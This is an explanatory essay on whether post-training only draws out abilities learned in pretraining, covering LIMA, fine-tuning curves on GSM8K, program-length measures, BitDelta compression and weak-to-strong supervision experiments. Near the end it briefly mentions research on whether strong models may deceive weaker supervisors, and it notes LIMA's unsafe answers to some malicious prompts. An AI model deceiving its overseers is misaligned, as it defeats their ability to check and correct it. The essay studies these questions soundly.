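The commenter's argument is stronger. Whether the hypothesis implies the corollary depends on what the hypothesis means, so "regardless" can't be right. Zhou and colleagues asserted the implication, so if the corollary is false, they were wrong about something, but the mistake could be in the premise about how quickly models learn a style.

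The argument about deceptive authors assumes that the model acquired its range of characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning only selects among them, which is very close to the hypothesis. If the argument is sound, the hypothesis could be true and the corollary false. The argument would apply to a million examples as much as to a thousand, so it is an objection to learning from demonstrations in general, not to small sets in particular.

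The author conceded that Zhou and colleagues never say what "sufficiently" means, and that they might be satisfied with a model that responds safely 80% of the time. Another commenter showed how widely the possible standards differ. "99.7% aligned" could mean that three responses in every thousand are bad, which is alarming if one bad response could be a catastrophe, or it could mean 99.7% confidence that the system will be safe whatever anyone types, which is reassuring.

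### Words that can absorb a bad result

"Sufficiently" is one of several words that let a defender accept an awkward result and keep the hypothesis:

| Phrase | Awkward result | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| "almost entirely" | Fine-tuning on 100 news events raised Llama 3 8B's score on two-step questions about them from 12 to 37 | A hundred facts are very few compared with what pretraining teaches |
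| "sufficiently tune" | LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts | It was good enough for a research model |
| "rather small" | Scores on GSM8K were still rising at 7,500 examples | 7,500 examples are few beside trillions of tokens |
| "capabilities" | Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B from 13.0% to 55.7% on the 2024 AIME | The model could already solve such problems and now does so reliably |

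Any of these replies might be correct. The trouble is that a defender can choose among them after seeing the result.

Ambiguity in the word "pretraining" can also make the hypothesis harder to falsify. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) discusses a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions. Such a model doesn't learn to correct its own mistakes, and a short period of post-training is too late to teach it how. LoRA fails, and full fine-tuning works only if it lasts about as long as pretraining did, and the paper calls that "effectively continued pretraining".

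Comparing a long training run to pretraining is a reasonable way to describe the resources it takes. But classifying the run as pretraining for that reason would make the hypothesis true by definition, because any training long enough to teach a new skill would count as pretraining. Under Lambert's broader definition of post-training, the same run would be evidence against the hypothesis.

Critics have just as much freedom, because they can call any gain a new skill. When a base model gets the egg problem right after showing its working, a critic can say that it has acquired the skill of setting out a problem. A critic could likewise say that the prompt Lin and colleagues used to turn base models into assistants teaches the skill of conversation. Zhou and colleagues themselves called the use of headings an ability. If every higher score counts as a new skill, only post-training that raised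 no scores could support the hypothesis.

Li and Liu warn that a gain after training doesn't by itself show whether the training created an ability. They ask researchers to report where the candidate answers came from, what signal selected among them, and whether training widened the range of answers the model could reach. Both sides of the debate would have to meet this requirement, but it doesn't settle what to call a given result.

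### What would refute the saturation and style readings

The saturation reading is the easiest to refute. Testing it requires choosing a task and a number of examples, then checking whether scores keep rising beyond that number. Raghavendra and colleagues did this and found that scores on several tasks kept rising beyond 1,000 examples, so the reading is false for those tasks at that number.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that some tasks may need arbitrarily large amounts of information for very high scores, so under the information reading, finding such a task would add a point to the curve relating information to score but would not refute the hypothesis.

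Refuting the style reading requires showing that post-training changes how many answers are right while their form stays the same. Gekhman and colleagues observed this when two training sets in the same format led to slightly different accuracy on facts that neither set contained.

Large differences between base and post-trained models are less conclusive than small ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the high end of post-trained models' scores for a given amount of pretraining compute and compares it with base models' scores. Base models come close to that limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge, but fall well below it on IFEval and the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. This fits the idea that facts come from pretraining while reasoning and instruction following gain from later training.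 But a base model's score depends heavily on its prompt, so presentation could still account for part of the gap in mathematics.

Comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones is fairer when the base models are given worked examples. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses this method to test whether instruction tuning fundamentally changes what models can do, and its subtitle reports an "unexpected convergence" between instruction tuning and prompting with examples. It also cites evidence that tuned models struggle with addition in base 9, which follows the same logic as ordinary addition but drops the usual assumption of base 10. This suggests that tuned models still rely on patterns from pretraining. But a model could also do well on this test because it learned base-9 addition in pretraining, so a good score would be weak evidence against the hypothesis unless one knew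 what the pretraining data contained.

### Models whose pretraining lacks the ability

The elicitation reading has the same difficulty. To refute it, someone has to show that post-training gave a model an ability that its pretraining could not have supplied. This is almost impossible when the model was pretrained on web data, because nobody knows everything in that data. In several recent projects, researchers have avoided the problem by choosing the pretraining data themselves.

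The model talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The corpus contains no computer programs unless later text was included by mistake. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers' page for the models, also offers a modern model for comparison, with the same architecture and amount of training compute.

*Introducing talkie* tested pairs of such models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Each prompt included example Python functions, and a problem counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in 100 attempts. One problem gave a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, and asked for the decoder. The old-text model solved it by copying the encoder and changing a plus sign to a minus.

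Critics of the hypothesis can point out that the model cannot have learned Python in pretraining, so the prompt must have given it something new. Supporters can answer that shift ciphers are ancient, and that a model can learn from old books that subtraction undoes addition. The prompt probably gave the model only new notation for an idea it already had, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts.

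A later experiment is harder to explain as elicitation. *talkie-1930-coder* is the same base model after fine-tuning on 100,000 records of an AI agent working on software problems. It was tested five times on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and solved 16 to 23 tasks in each run, an average of 4.48%. Pretraining could have supplied general abilities such as following an argument, but not practice in repairing Python code. If the pretraining corpus is clean, the strict claim that post-training only draws out existing abilities is false.

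The result is weaker evidence against the claim that abilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, since the score is low and 100,000 long records are a lot of training data. The chat version of talkie is also poorly suited to such tests, because it could have picked up some present-day knowledge during fine-tuning. It learned from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, but the programmer Simon Willison points out that its developers also used modern models to help fine-tune it.

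*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) tests fine-tuning on networks that start from random weights, on the reasoning that they should fail entirely if post-training merely unlocks existing abilities. After heavy fine-tuning on mathematics and code, these networks achieved "surprisingly competitive results", although pretrained models still did better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, by contrast, never got a randomly initialized version of Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. The amount of fine-tuning is a likely reason for the difference.

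Enough post-training can teach a network from scratch, but this doesn't show that post-training does the same thing in a pretrained network. Similarly, a beginner and a fluent speaker can both take a French course and pass the exam, but only the beginner will have learned French from the course.

The most carefully controlled study is on reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems. A program generated each problem from a diagram of quantities and the operations connecting them, so the researchers knew exactly how many operations each problem required. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

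In one experiment, the models saw 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They could then solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations if given 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. The team applied reinforcement learning to 200,000 samples from different ranges of difficulty:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but it solved no more of them in 128 attempts, whichever range it had trained on.
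- Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations increased the share solved within 128 attempts, both in that range and among problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest improvement the team reports from well-chosen difficulty is 42%.

Under Li and Liu's definition, the gain on the longest problems counts as creation at a budget of 128 attempts, because the base model almost never reached those solutions. So this result refutes the elicitation reading at that budget. A defender can still say that pretraining taught the model every operation and that the model only learned afterward to make longer chains of them.

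The other experiment varied the setting of the problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, while the arithmetic stayed the same. In pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. Zhang and colleagues varied how common the second setting was and then applied reinforcement learning to both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to carry their skill over to it. At 1% they succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

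This supports the view that reinforcement learning needs something from pretraining to build on, but it is odd support for the hypothesis. The models had already learned to reason through long problems. They lacked familiarity with a different surface, which sounds more like format than capability, yet post-training could not supply it from nothing. The exposure needed was also not tiny in absolute terms. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% of the data is 100 million tokens, over a hundred times as much text as LIMA's training set. The experiment also provides little evidence about supervised fine-tuning, which could have shown the models solved problems in the new setting.

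### Why a failed search for a short program proves little

The information reading would be false if, for most complex tasks of practical interest, no short program could get a pretrained model to score well. Nobody has shown this, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

The reading is much easier to support than to refute, because one working program, such as the 4,358-bit one for GSM8K, is proof that a program of its length is enough. To prove that no program of that length would work, one would have to rule out about 10¹³¹² candidates. A limit on running time would make it possible in principle to test them one by one, but there are far too many to test in practice. If researchers search for a short program and fail, one may still exist that a better search would find.

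Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition also refers to "many complex tasks" without giving a number. Finding one task that provably needs a long program even with the model would not refute the claim, and finding a hundred might not either. It also isn't clear how to count tasks, since translating English into fifty languages could count as one or fifty. The claim can't strictly be confirmed in full either, because that requires proof that the tasks would need long programs without the model, but supporters can at least demonstrate the other half, that short programs are enough with it.

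Lower bounds are possible for some tasks. Suppose someone draws 1,000 random ten-digit telephone numbers after a model is finished, and the task is to recite the whole directory. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible directories, or about 2³³²¹⁹. Each program can produce at most one of them, and there are fewer than 2³³⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 33,000 bits. The chance that any of these programs produces the right directory is therefore less than

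2³³⁰⁰¹ / 2³³²¹⁹ = 2⁻²¹⁸

which is below one in 10⁶⁵. Almost certainly, then, the task needs more than 33,000 bits, however cleverly anyone searches. A larger directory would need proportionally more.

The proof works because nothing in the model could predict the numbers. It fails for word problems because their answers follow from the questions, so a short program that produces the answers might always exist. Lower bounds of this kind can show that post-training has to supply unpredictable facts, which few people would dispute, but not that it has to supply the skills the argument is about.

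### Fixing the terms before the experiment

For skills, a more practical remedy is to define the vague terms before training begins. A supporter could name the tasks, the base model, the largest number of examples that counts as "rather small" and the score that counts as "sufficient". They would also need to say within how many attempts the base model must succeed for an ability to count as already present, and let someone else look for the best prompt.

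*Primitives and Paths* (2026) pursues the related idea of predicting what post-training can do from what the base model already has. It reads Zhang and colleagues' results as a sign that reinforcement learning combines and amplifies skills the model has already learned, while mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, can supply missing ones. Someone could test a base model's separate skills, write down which combinations of them reinforcement learning will and will not produce, and then run the training. If the model regularly acquired skills that the prediction had ruled out, that would count against the elicitation reading.

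Researchers could use the talkie models to quantify "almost entirely". Suppose, hypothetically, that the vintage model and its modern twin receive the same fine-tuning on software repair, then solve 4.5% and 30% of the tasks. Access to modern text in pretraining would account for 25.5 of the twin's 30 points, or 85%. If the researchers had defined "almost entirely" beforehand as at least 90%, the claim would have failed for this task. They would also have to fix the amount of fine-tuning in advance, because with enough of it the vintage model might catch up.

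## Why the same results led to opposite verdicts

Researchers have rarely fixed these terms in advance and have drawn opposite conclusions about the hypothesis from very similar results. The clearest case is fine-tuning on mathematics problems, where accuracy rises fast at first and then more slowly. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is an over-simplification. Lambert concludes that post-training draws out what the base model already has, but that the hypothesis is still wrong. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues count high accuracy from a short program as evidence for the hypothesis.

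### Two true statements about one curve

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, Raghavendra and colleagues fitted the curve P = 19.47 × D^(1/7.66), where P is the accuracy in percent and D the number of training examples. It gives:

P(100) = 19.47 × 100^(1/7.66) ≈ 35.5%

P(1,000) = 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66) ≈ 48.0%

P(7,500) = 19.47 × 7,500^(1/7.66) ≈ 62.4%

Much of the gain comes early. With 1,000 examples, or 13% of the full set, the model reaches 77% of its final score. Each additional hundred examples adds about 1.4 points on average between 100 and 1,000 examples, but about 0.2 between 1,000 and 7,500.

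The gains also continue. The last 6,500 examples add 14.4 points, more than the 12.5 points from the 900 before them.

The scale of the graph's horizontal axis also affects how the results look. On a linear scale, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, so the model seems to have almost finished learning. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase in examples, the same curve bends upwards, so learning seems to be speeding up.

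The choice of task and model matters too. The coefficients for two other cases give quite different shapes:

| Model and task | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full set | Share of final score at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 35.5% | 48.0% | 62.4% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 53.3% | 68.7% | 85.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B, coding | 33.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% | 82% |

In coding, a hundred of the full set's 10,000 examples are enough to reach most of the final score, but a base model doesn't start from zero. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B already scores about 56% with five worked examples in its prompt, a level the fitted curve reaches only at about 3,300 fine-tuning examples. Measured from that baseline, the first 3,300 examples add nothing, and the entire gain of about six points comes later. Whether most of the gain comes early therefore depends on the starting point. The early rise may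 well be elicitation, since a prompt achieves as much. The late rise is harder to explain that way, which suggests looking there for a new skill.

### The curve for 14 million examples

Lambert's argument is about a curve that extends to much more training data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on NVIDIA's *OpenMathInstruct-2*, a dataset of about 14 million mathematics problems with solutions, scores 67.8% on the MATH benchmark and 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 51.9% and 84.5% for Meta's own tuned version.

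In his Interconnects essay, Lambert uses this dataset to illustrate the case against elicitation. If scores keep improving with up to 14.3 million examples, post-training seems to be teaching the model specific skills. He replies that the vast majority of the gains come at the beginning of training, as one would expect if training draws out something already in the model.

The trouble is that a power law always has a steep beginning, however much data there is. If N is the size of the full set, the share of the final score that a model reaches after D examples is

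P(D) / P(N) = (D / N)^(1/b)

"The beginning of training" is a fraction of the data, whereas the corollary's "rather small set" is an absolute number of examples. With b = 7.66, the first tenth of the data gives 74% of the final score. A tenth of GSM8K is 750 examples, but a tenth of OpenMathInstruct-2 is 1.43 million, over a thousand times as many as LIMA has. The exponent may well be different for OpenMathInstruct-2, but the distinction doesn't depend on its exact value.

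Lambert writes that, as a rough industry norm, developers can do excellent post-training with "only 1 million prompts" at the instruction-tuning stage. That is far fewer than 14.3 million but far more than 1,000. It also isn't obvious what to count as an example. According to NVIDIA, the 14 million pairs contain only about 600,000 different questions, so each question appears with 23 solutions on average.

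The same dataset did much less for a larger model. The 70-billion-parameter model tuned on it scores 71.9% on MATH, against 68.0% for Meta's tuned version, and 94.9% on GSM8K, against 95.1%. The GSM8K scores leave little room for improvement, and both comparisons are between tuned models, so they don't show how much either gained over its base. Still, someone who started with the larger model would have had much less reason to think that millions of examples teach new skills.

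In the same essay, Lambert accepts the elicitation theory, which he treats as the same thing as the hypothesis, and then says that the hypothesis is wrong. He rejects the idea that post-training is a small matter of style that needs only a few thousand examples. He says that training on that many examples can change a model a lot and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but that those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks.

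His counterexample is a base model that learns long chains of thought from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then does better on a range of reasoning tests. This result counts against the hypothesis under the style reading, but it could support it under the elicitation reading, because improvement on tests that the training did not cover suggests that the model already had some of what it needed.

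### Earlier results counted in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reinterpret three earlier studies using their measure, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues first accept the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues that a few examples don't bring a model to its best score. But they reply that the hypothesis doesn't have to require the best score, and they define it so that the required score can vary. By their measure, even the largest training set on the GSM8K curve is small. If a worked problem takes about 150 bits to store, as in the earlier example of a training set, then 7,500 problems take 1.1 million bits, or 140 kilobytes. That is slightly smaller than a program they consider very small, the 151-kilobyte one that brings Olmo3 32B to 78.4%. So the entire rise that Raghavendra and colleagues present as evidence against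 the hypothesis falls within a range of sizes that Vergara-Browne and colleagues would call superficial, although it ends at a score below 78.4%.

This reply changes the question. It fairly answers anyone who thinks rising scores alone refute the hypothesis, since Zhou and colleagues wrote only that a small set of examples could "sufficiently" tune a model. But Raghavendra and colleagues also claim that the later examples improve reasoning, and program length has no bearing on that claim.

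The two teams also use "saturate" differently. Vergara-Browne and colleagues evidently mean getting close to a perfect score, since they could not improve much on 78.4% even with their longest programs, yet suggest that saturating the task may need considerably more information. Raghavendra and colleagues call performance saturated when more examples no longer improve it. In that sense, Olmo3 32B had nearly saturated at 151 kilobytes, with a fifth of the problems still unsolved. The curve in bits also shows the familiar diminishing returns, as going from 72.2% to 78.4% takes a program about 275 times as long.

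In the second study, Chen and colleagues call a change superficial if a correction to the output layer can reproduce it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3 7B on GSM8K and got neither a short program nor high accuracy. They see no reason to limit superficiality to what a linear layer can extract.

That last objection is a good one, and Chen and colleagues' own results help support it. For Llama 2 13B, the new output layer reproduced 62% of the gain in GSM8K accuracy from tuning, and the URIAL prompt reproduced 43%. The prompt would take perhaps two or three thousand bits to store, while an output-layer correction for a model of this kind has over a hundred million parameters, or more than 1.6 billion bits. If "superficial" means that little has to be added, the prompt is far more superficial than the output layer. The prompt's effect depends on the model,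 though, as it raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy only from 3.7% to 4.9%.

The rest of the criticism overlooks Chen and colleagues' aim, which was to find out which part of tuning leaves the inner layers alone. A correction can answer that question however many bits it takes. The two methods may also have differed. Chen and colleagues trained the layer to match the outputs of an already tuned model, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe their version as fine-tuning and don't mention this step. If they left it out, their low accuracy is weak evidence about the original method.

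The third study is about compression. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, wanted to store and run many fine-tuned versions of one base model cheaply. They subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's and keep only the sign of each difference, together with one number per weight matrix for the typical size:

Δ = W(tuned) − W(base)

compressed Δ = α × sign(Δ), where α starts as the average size of the entries in Δ

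If four weights changed by +0.003, −0.001, +0.002 and −0.002, α is 0.002 and the compressed changes are +0.002, −0.002, +0.002 and −0.002. Each change then takes one bit to store. A short training run adjusts α to bring the compressed model's outputs closer to the tuned model's.

Liu and colleagues report that compressing the changes made by fine-tuning loses little performance. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B scored 13.57% as a base model, 22.74% after Meta's tuning and 20.24% with the compressed changes, which keeps 73% of the gain. The 13B model kept 88% of its gain. Liu and colleagues had the intuition that fine-tuning adds less new information than pretraining, and they take the result to show how redundant the added information may be.

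Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that such results "understate" the information that fine-tuning adds, but they presumably meant "overstate". In their example, one bit per parameter comes to 3 × 10⁹ bits for a 3-billion-parameter model, while the mathematics training set compresses to 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program could store the training set and repeat the training, so one bit per parameter is about a hundred times too much.

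With that correction, the reply answers the original claim and strengthens it. One bit per parameter is a rate, and for a 7-billion-parameter model it adds up to nearly 900 megabytes. If the real amount is much lower, fine-tuning adds even less than Liu and colleagues thought. The hundredfold figure doesn't carry over directly to Llama 2's chat models, because Meta trained those on other and broader data. The shorter program also wouldn't serve Liu and colleagues' purpose, since a server would have to repeat the fine-tuning to get the model back.

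Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only the 16 most important directions in each matrix of changes. Llama 2 7B then scored 7.13% on GSM8K, worse than with no tuning. With 128 directions it scored 17.82%. So the tuning still works when each change is reduced to its sign, but not when only a few directions are kept. The same change in the weights therefore looks small when measured in bits per weight and large when measured by the number of directions, which leads to opposite verdicts on whether the tuning is superficial.

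### The verdicts side by side

The next table shows what each team measured and what its results would mean under the other readings. Liu and colleagues were not testing the hypothesis, so their row covers only their claim about added information.

| Study | Reading assumed | Measure | Threshold | Verdict | Verdict under other readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Saturation, and partly style | Accuracy by number of examples | No further gain after a small set | An over-simplification | Information: for it, if 62% is high enough. Elicitation: open, because a prompt achieves most of the gain |
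| Lambert | Elicitation for the theory he accepts, style and small data for the claim he rejects | Share of the gain that comes early, and results of reinforcement learning | None stated | Elicitation is right, the hypothesis is wrong | Saturation: against it, because scores rise over millions of examples. Information: open without program lengths |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Information | Accuracy by program length | None fixed | For it | Saturation: against it at a few hundred bytes. Style: against it, if style cannot affect correctness |
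| Chen and colleagues | Style, defined by the output layer | Share of the gain that a new output layer reproduces | The whole gain | Largely but not entirely superficial | Information: open, because the correction is long but a shorter program may exist. Elicitation: open for the part the layer misses |
| Liu and colleagues | Information, counted per weight | Score after compression | Little loss of score | Fine-tuning adds little information | Style: against it, because accuracy on GSM8K rises. Saturation: not tested |

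Different thresholds account for much of the disagreement. Raghavendra and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both set demanding standards: the first require the score to stop rising, and the second require the output layer to reproduce everything. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no standard, so their verdict for the hypothesis rests on a judgement that 545 bytes is small and 72.2% is high.

### Disagreements about words

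Several of these disputes disappear once the terms are defined. Raghavendra and colleagues and Vergara-Browne and colleagues agree that accuracy on grade-school mathematics keeps rising after the first small addition. Both would reject the hypothesis for this task if it means that a thousand examples are enough to reach a model's best score, but both have results that fit the claim that a few kilobytes can produce a large improvement.

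Lambert also agrees with Vergara-Browne and colleagues that most of a tuned model's performance depends on what it learned in pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback and group him with the critics who expect quick saturation. In the Interconnects essay, his main complaint is that the word "superficial" misdescribes a change with such large effects, a disagreement that can be settled without a new experiment.

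The dispute over the output layer also arises mostly because the two teams ask different questions. One asks where in the network the change has to happen, and the other asks how much information the change takes. A change confined to the last layer can still take a billion bits to specify, and a prompt of a few hundred bytes can affect every layer.

### Learned reasoning or more reliable reasoning

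Agreeing on terms would not settle what happens along the later part of the curve. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that models may only learn to apply their reasoning better, yet they infer that pretraining does not supply all of a model's capabilities. That inference clearly follows only if the models learned new reasoning.

Accuracy cannot separate the two, because it combines them:

accuracy = share of problems within reach × chance of solving a problem within reach

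Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has no chance at all on the problems out of its reach and the same chance on each of the others. Two invented models could then follow the fitted curve from 48% to 62.4%:

| | Within reach | Chance on each | Accuracy | With many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable model, 1,000 examples | 80% | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| More reliable model, 7,500 examples | 80% | 78% | 62.4% | 80% |
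| Learning model, 1,000 examples | 53.3% | 90% | 48% | 53.3% |
| Learning model, 7,500 examples | 69.3% | 90% | 62.4% | 69.3% |

The more reliable model can still solve only the problems it could solve before, while the learning model can solve 16% more of the problems. Sorting the wrong answers by type, as Raghavendra and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish these cases, because lacking a method and failing to use it both count as reasoning errors.

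NVIDIA's results for its finished models show that repeated attempts help. When the 8-billion-parameter model answered each question 256 times and gave its most common answer, its MATH score rose from 67.8% to 76.1%. The larger model's rose from 71.9% to 79.6%. Voting in this way needs no answer key, so the gain of about eight points shows that each model's single answers were still unreliable after 14 million training examples. These scores are only from the end of training, though. The same comparison at earlier points would be needed to show whether the examples had made the models more reliable or enabled them to solve new problems.

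Someone who counts reliability as part of ability would say that both invented models had learned something, while a supporter of the elicitation reading would say that only the second had. They differ here only in how they use the word "learned". But which of the two a real model resembles is a matter of fact, and the answer could differ between the first thousand examples and the next six thousand.

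## What the ambiguity means for training strong models with weak supervisors

When the supervisor knows less than the model, it can also be unclear whether training makes the model more reliable or teaches it something new. RLHF may stop working once models do things that people can't check, such as writing a million lines of complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, studied a stand-in for this problem, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. After training on the small model's labels, the larger model usually did better at the task than the small one.

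### How much of the gap the student recovers

Burns and colleagues first fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels to make the weak supervisor. It labels a fresh set of examples, with some mistakes, and they fine-tune a large base model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tune a copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

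PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Each term is a score on the same test. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned a ten-million-fold range of pretraining compute. On 22 language benchmarks whose questions had two possible answers, students recovered over 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

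The team also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Burns and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained model should already represent such tasks well, so the weak supervisor doesn't have to teach it new capabilities, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". This is much like the superficial alignment hypothesis, with a weak model's labels in place of LIMA's thousand examples. Burns and colleagues do not cite the LIMA paper, so the comparison is only an analogy. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), despite its title, is about whether strong models may deceive weak ones. It similarly explains the gains by supposing that the strong model knows much that its supervisor doesn't.

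### Three explanations for one gain

Suppose the task is to judge whether a proposed solution to a word problem is right. In this invented example, the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 72%:

PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12 / 20 = 60%

The student may have gained its 12 points over the supervisor by learning the answer format. A base model can learn even from bad labels that it should give a verdict instead of continuing with another problem. Alternatively, the student may already have been able to check solutions and only needed the labels to get it to do so. Or it may have learned to check solutions from the labels, although four in ten were wrong.

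A student can learn from such poor labels by averaging out its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the solutions fall into recognisable kinds, each either always right or always wrong, and the supervisor labels 101 examples of each kind, with each label having an independent 60% chance of being correct. The majority label is then correct for about 98% of the kinds, so even a student that knew nothing about the task could easily outperform its supervisor. Real mistakes are less random, as Burns and colleagues point out. A supervisor that always forgets the broken eggs in the egg problem will approve the answer 17 every time, and averaging won't correct that mistake.

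Suppose the strong model, without any training, scores 70% with a prompt that fixes only the format. The weak labels then account for 2 of the 12 points. Measured from the prompted score, the student has recovered (72 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 20% of the gap. If the prompted score had been 75%, training on the weak labels would have produced a worse model than prompting alone, and the PGR would still be 60%.

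The ceiling is uncertain too. Burns and colleagues say the ceiling should intuitively correspond to everything the strong model knows, but the model reaches it by training on correct labels, which may teach the model something it didn't already know. If training on more correct labels raised the ceiling to 90%, the same student would have recovered only 40% of the gap.

The reason for the student's gain matters to anyone who hopes to supervise models with more knowledge than people have. If the gain is mostly format, a prompt would work as well, and the experiment is little evidence that weak supervision works. If the labels draw out an existing ability, flawed human labels might be enough wherever the student can already produce the answer. If the student learns the task from the labels, it will also learn any mistakes that people make consistently.

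### What a prompt gets from the strong model

In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues remove part of the format problem by replacing the student model's output layer with one that has only two outputs, so the student can't produce extra text or answer in the wrong layout. It still has to learn what question the two outputs are meant to answer.

They also compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the benchmarks. With correct labels, a five-example prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks for the largest models, but prompting worked poorly for most smaller ones. When the weak supervisor provided the five labels, the largest students did at least as well as they did after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the added reward for confidence generally did better than both.

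Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits, so a large student can hardly have learned a whole task from them. This is good evidence that the largest models already had much of the ability. But the examples show both how to answer and what to judge, so the result doesn't separate format from ability. Burns and colleagues also warn that the pretraining data probably contained similar questions, which may have helped prompting more than fine-tuning.

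In a further experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labeled the pictures used to train a newer network whose pretraining had used no labels. The newer network clearly outperformed AlexNet, and neither a prompt nor labels seen in pretraining can explain the improvement. But the network could still have learned the categories from AlexNet's imperfect labels.

The chess results show why it is important to compare students with a model of the same size that was not fine-tuned on puzzles. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the models could often find good moves without fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the model that was not fine-tuned. PGR doesn't capture this harm because it measures improvement over the supervisor's score.

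Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, start from the strong model's own score instead. They give it correct labels for easy questions, by fine-tuning or in the prompt, and test it on hard ones. Their measure is:

share recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three scores are on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the examples the model learned from, and "untrained" means it was given none. In one test, the easy word problems took two or three steps and the hard ones took six to eleven. Across four sets of questions, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap between the untrained and hard scores. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained score as the baseline because, in their experiments, the untrained strong model greatly outperformed a trained weaker one.

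"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" suggests that easy examples draw out knowledge and skills that also apply to hard questions. It measures the share of the improvement from training on hard examples that training on easy ones also achieves. But if both kinds of examples taught only the answer format, they would be equally useful and this share would be 100%. Comparing results with the model's performance before fine-tuning therefore shows whether the examples helped, but not how.

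### What weak labels change inside the model

Burns and colleagues also tested how easily the right answer could be read from the strong model's internal state. They froze the model and trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the final layer. Using correct labels, the probe averaged 72% on a subset of the language benchmarks, while fine-tuning the whole model averaged 82%. The ten-point gap is not superficial by roughly the standard of Chen and colleagues, which counts only what can be gained by changing the output layer as superficial.

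When the team first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe scored 78%, which closed 60% of the gap. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had changed the model's inner layers so that the correct answer was easier to read from them. That is more than a change in how the model words its answer, but the model may have learned something new or made something it already represented easier to access. The probe also relied on correct labels, which a real weak supervisor couldn't provide.

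The way accuracy changes during training is somewhat better evidence that the student already had the ability. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer of those errors. A model that needs only a little guidance to use what it knows would behave like this, though larger networks might also be better at ignoring noise.

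### Training without a supervisor

If weak labels only draw out what the strong model knows, it might do as well without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models produce their own labels. Their method starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and searches for a set with a high value of:

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

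Here yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, P is the base model's probability for that label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The score is high when the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels conflict, as they would if two different answers to the same problem were both marked right. The team then fine-tuned the base model on the labels it had found:

| Task | Base model, no examples | Trained on its own labels | Trained on outside labels |
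|---|---|---|---|
| Judging GSM8K solutions | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
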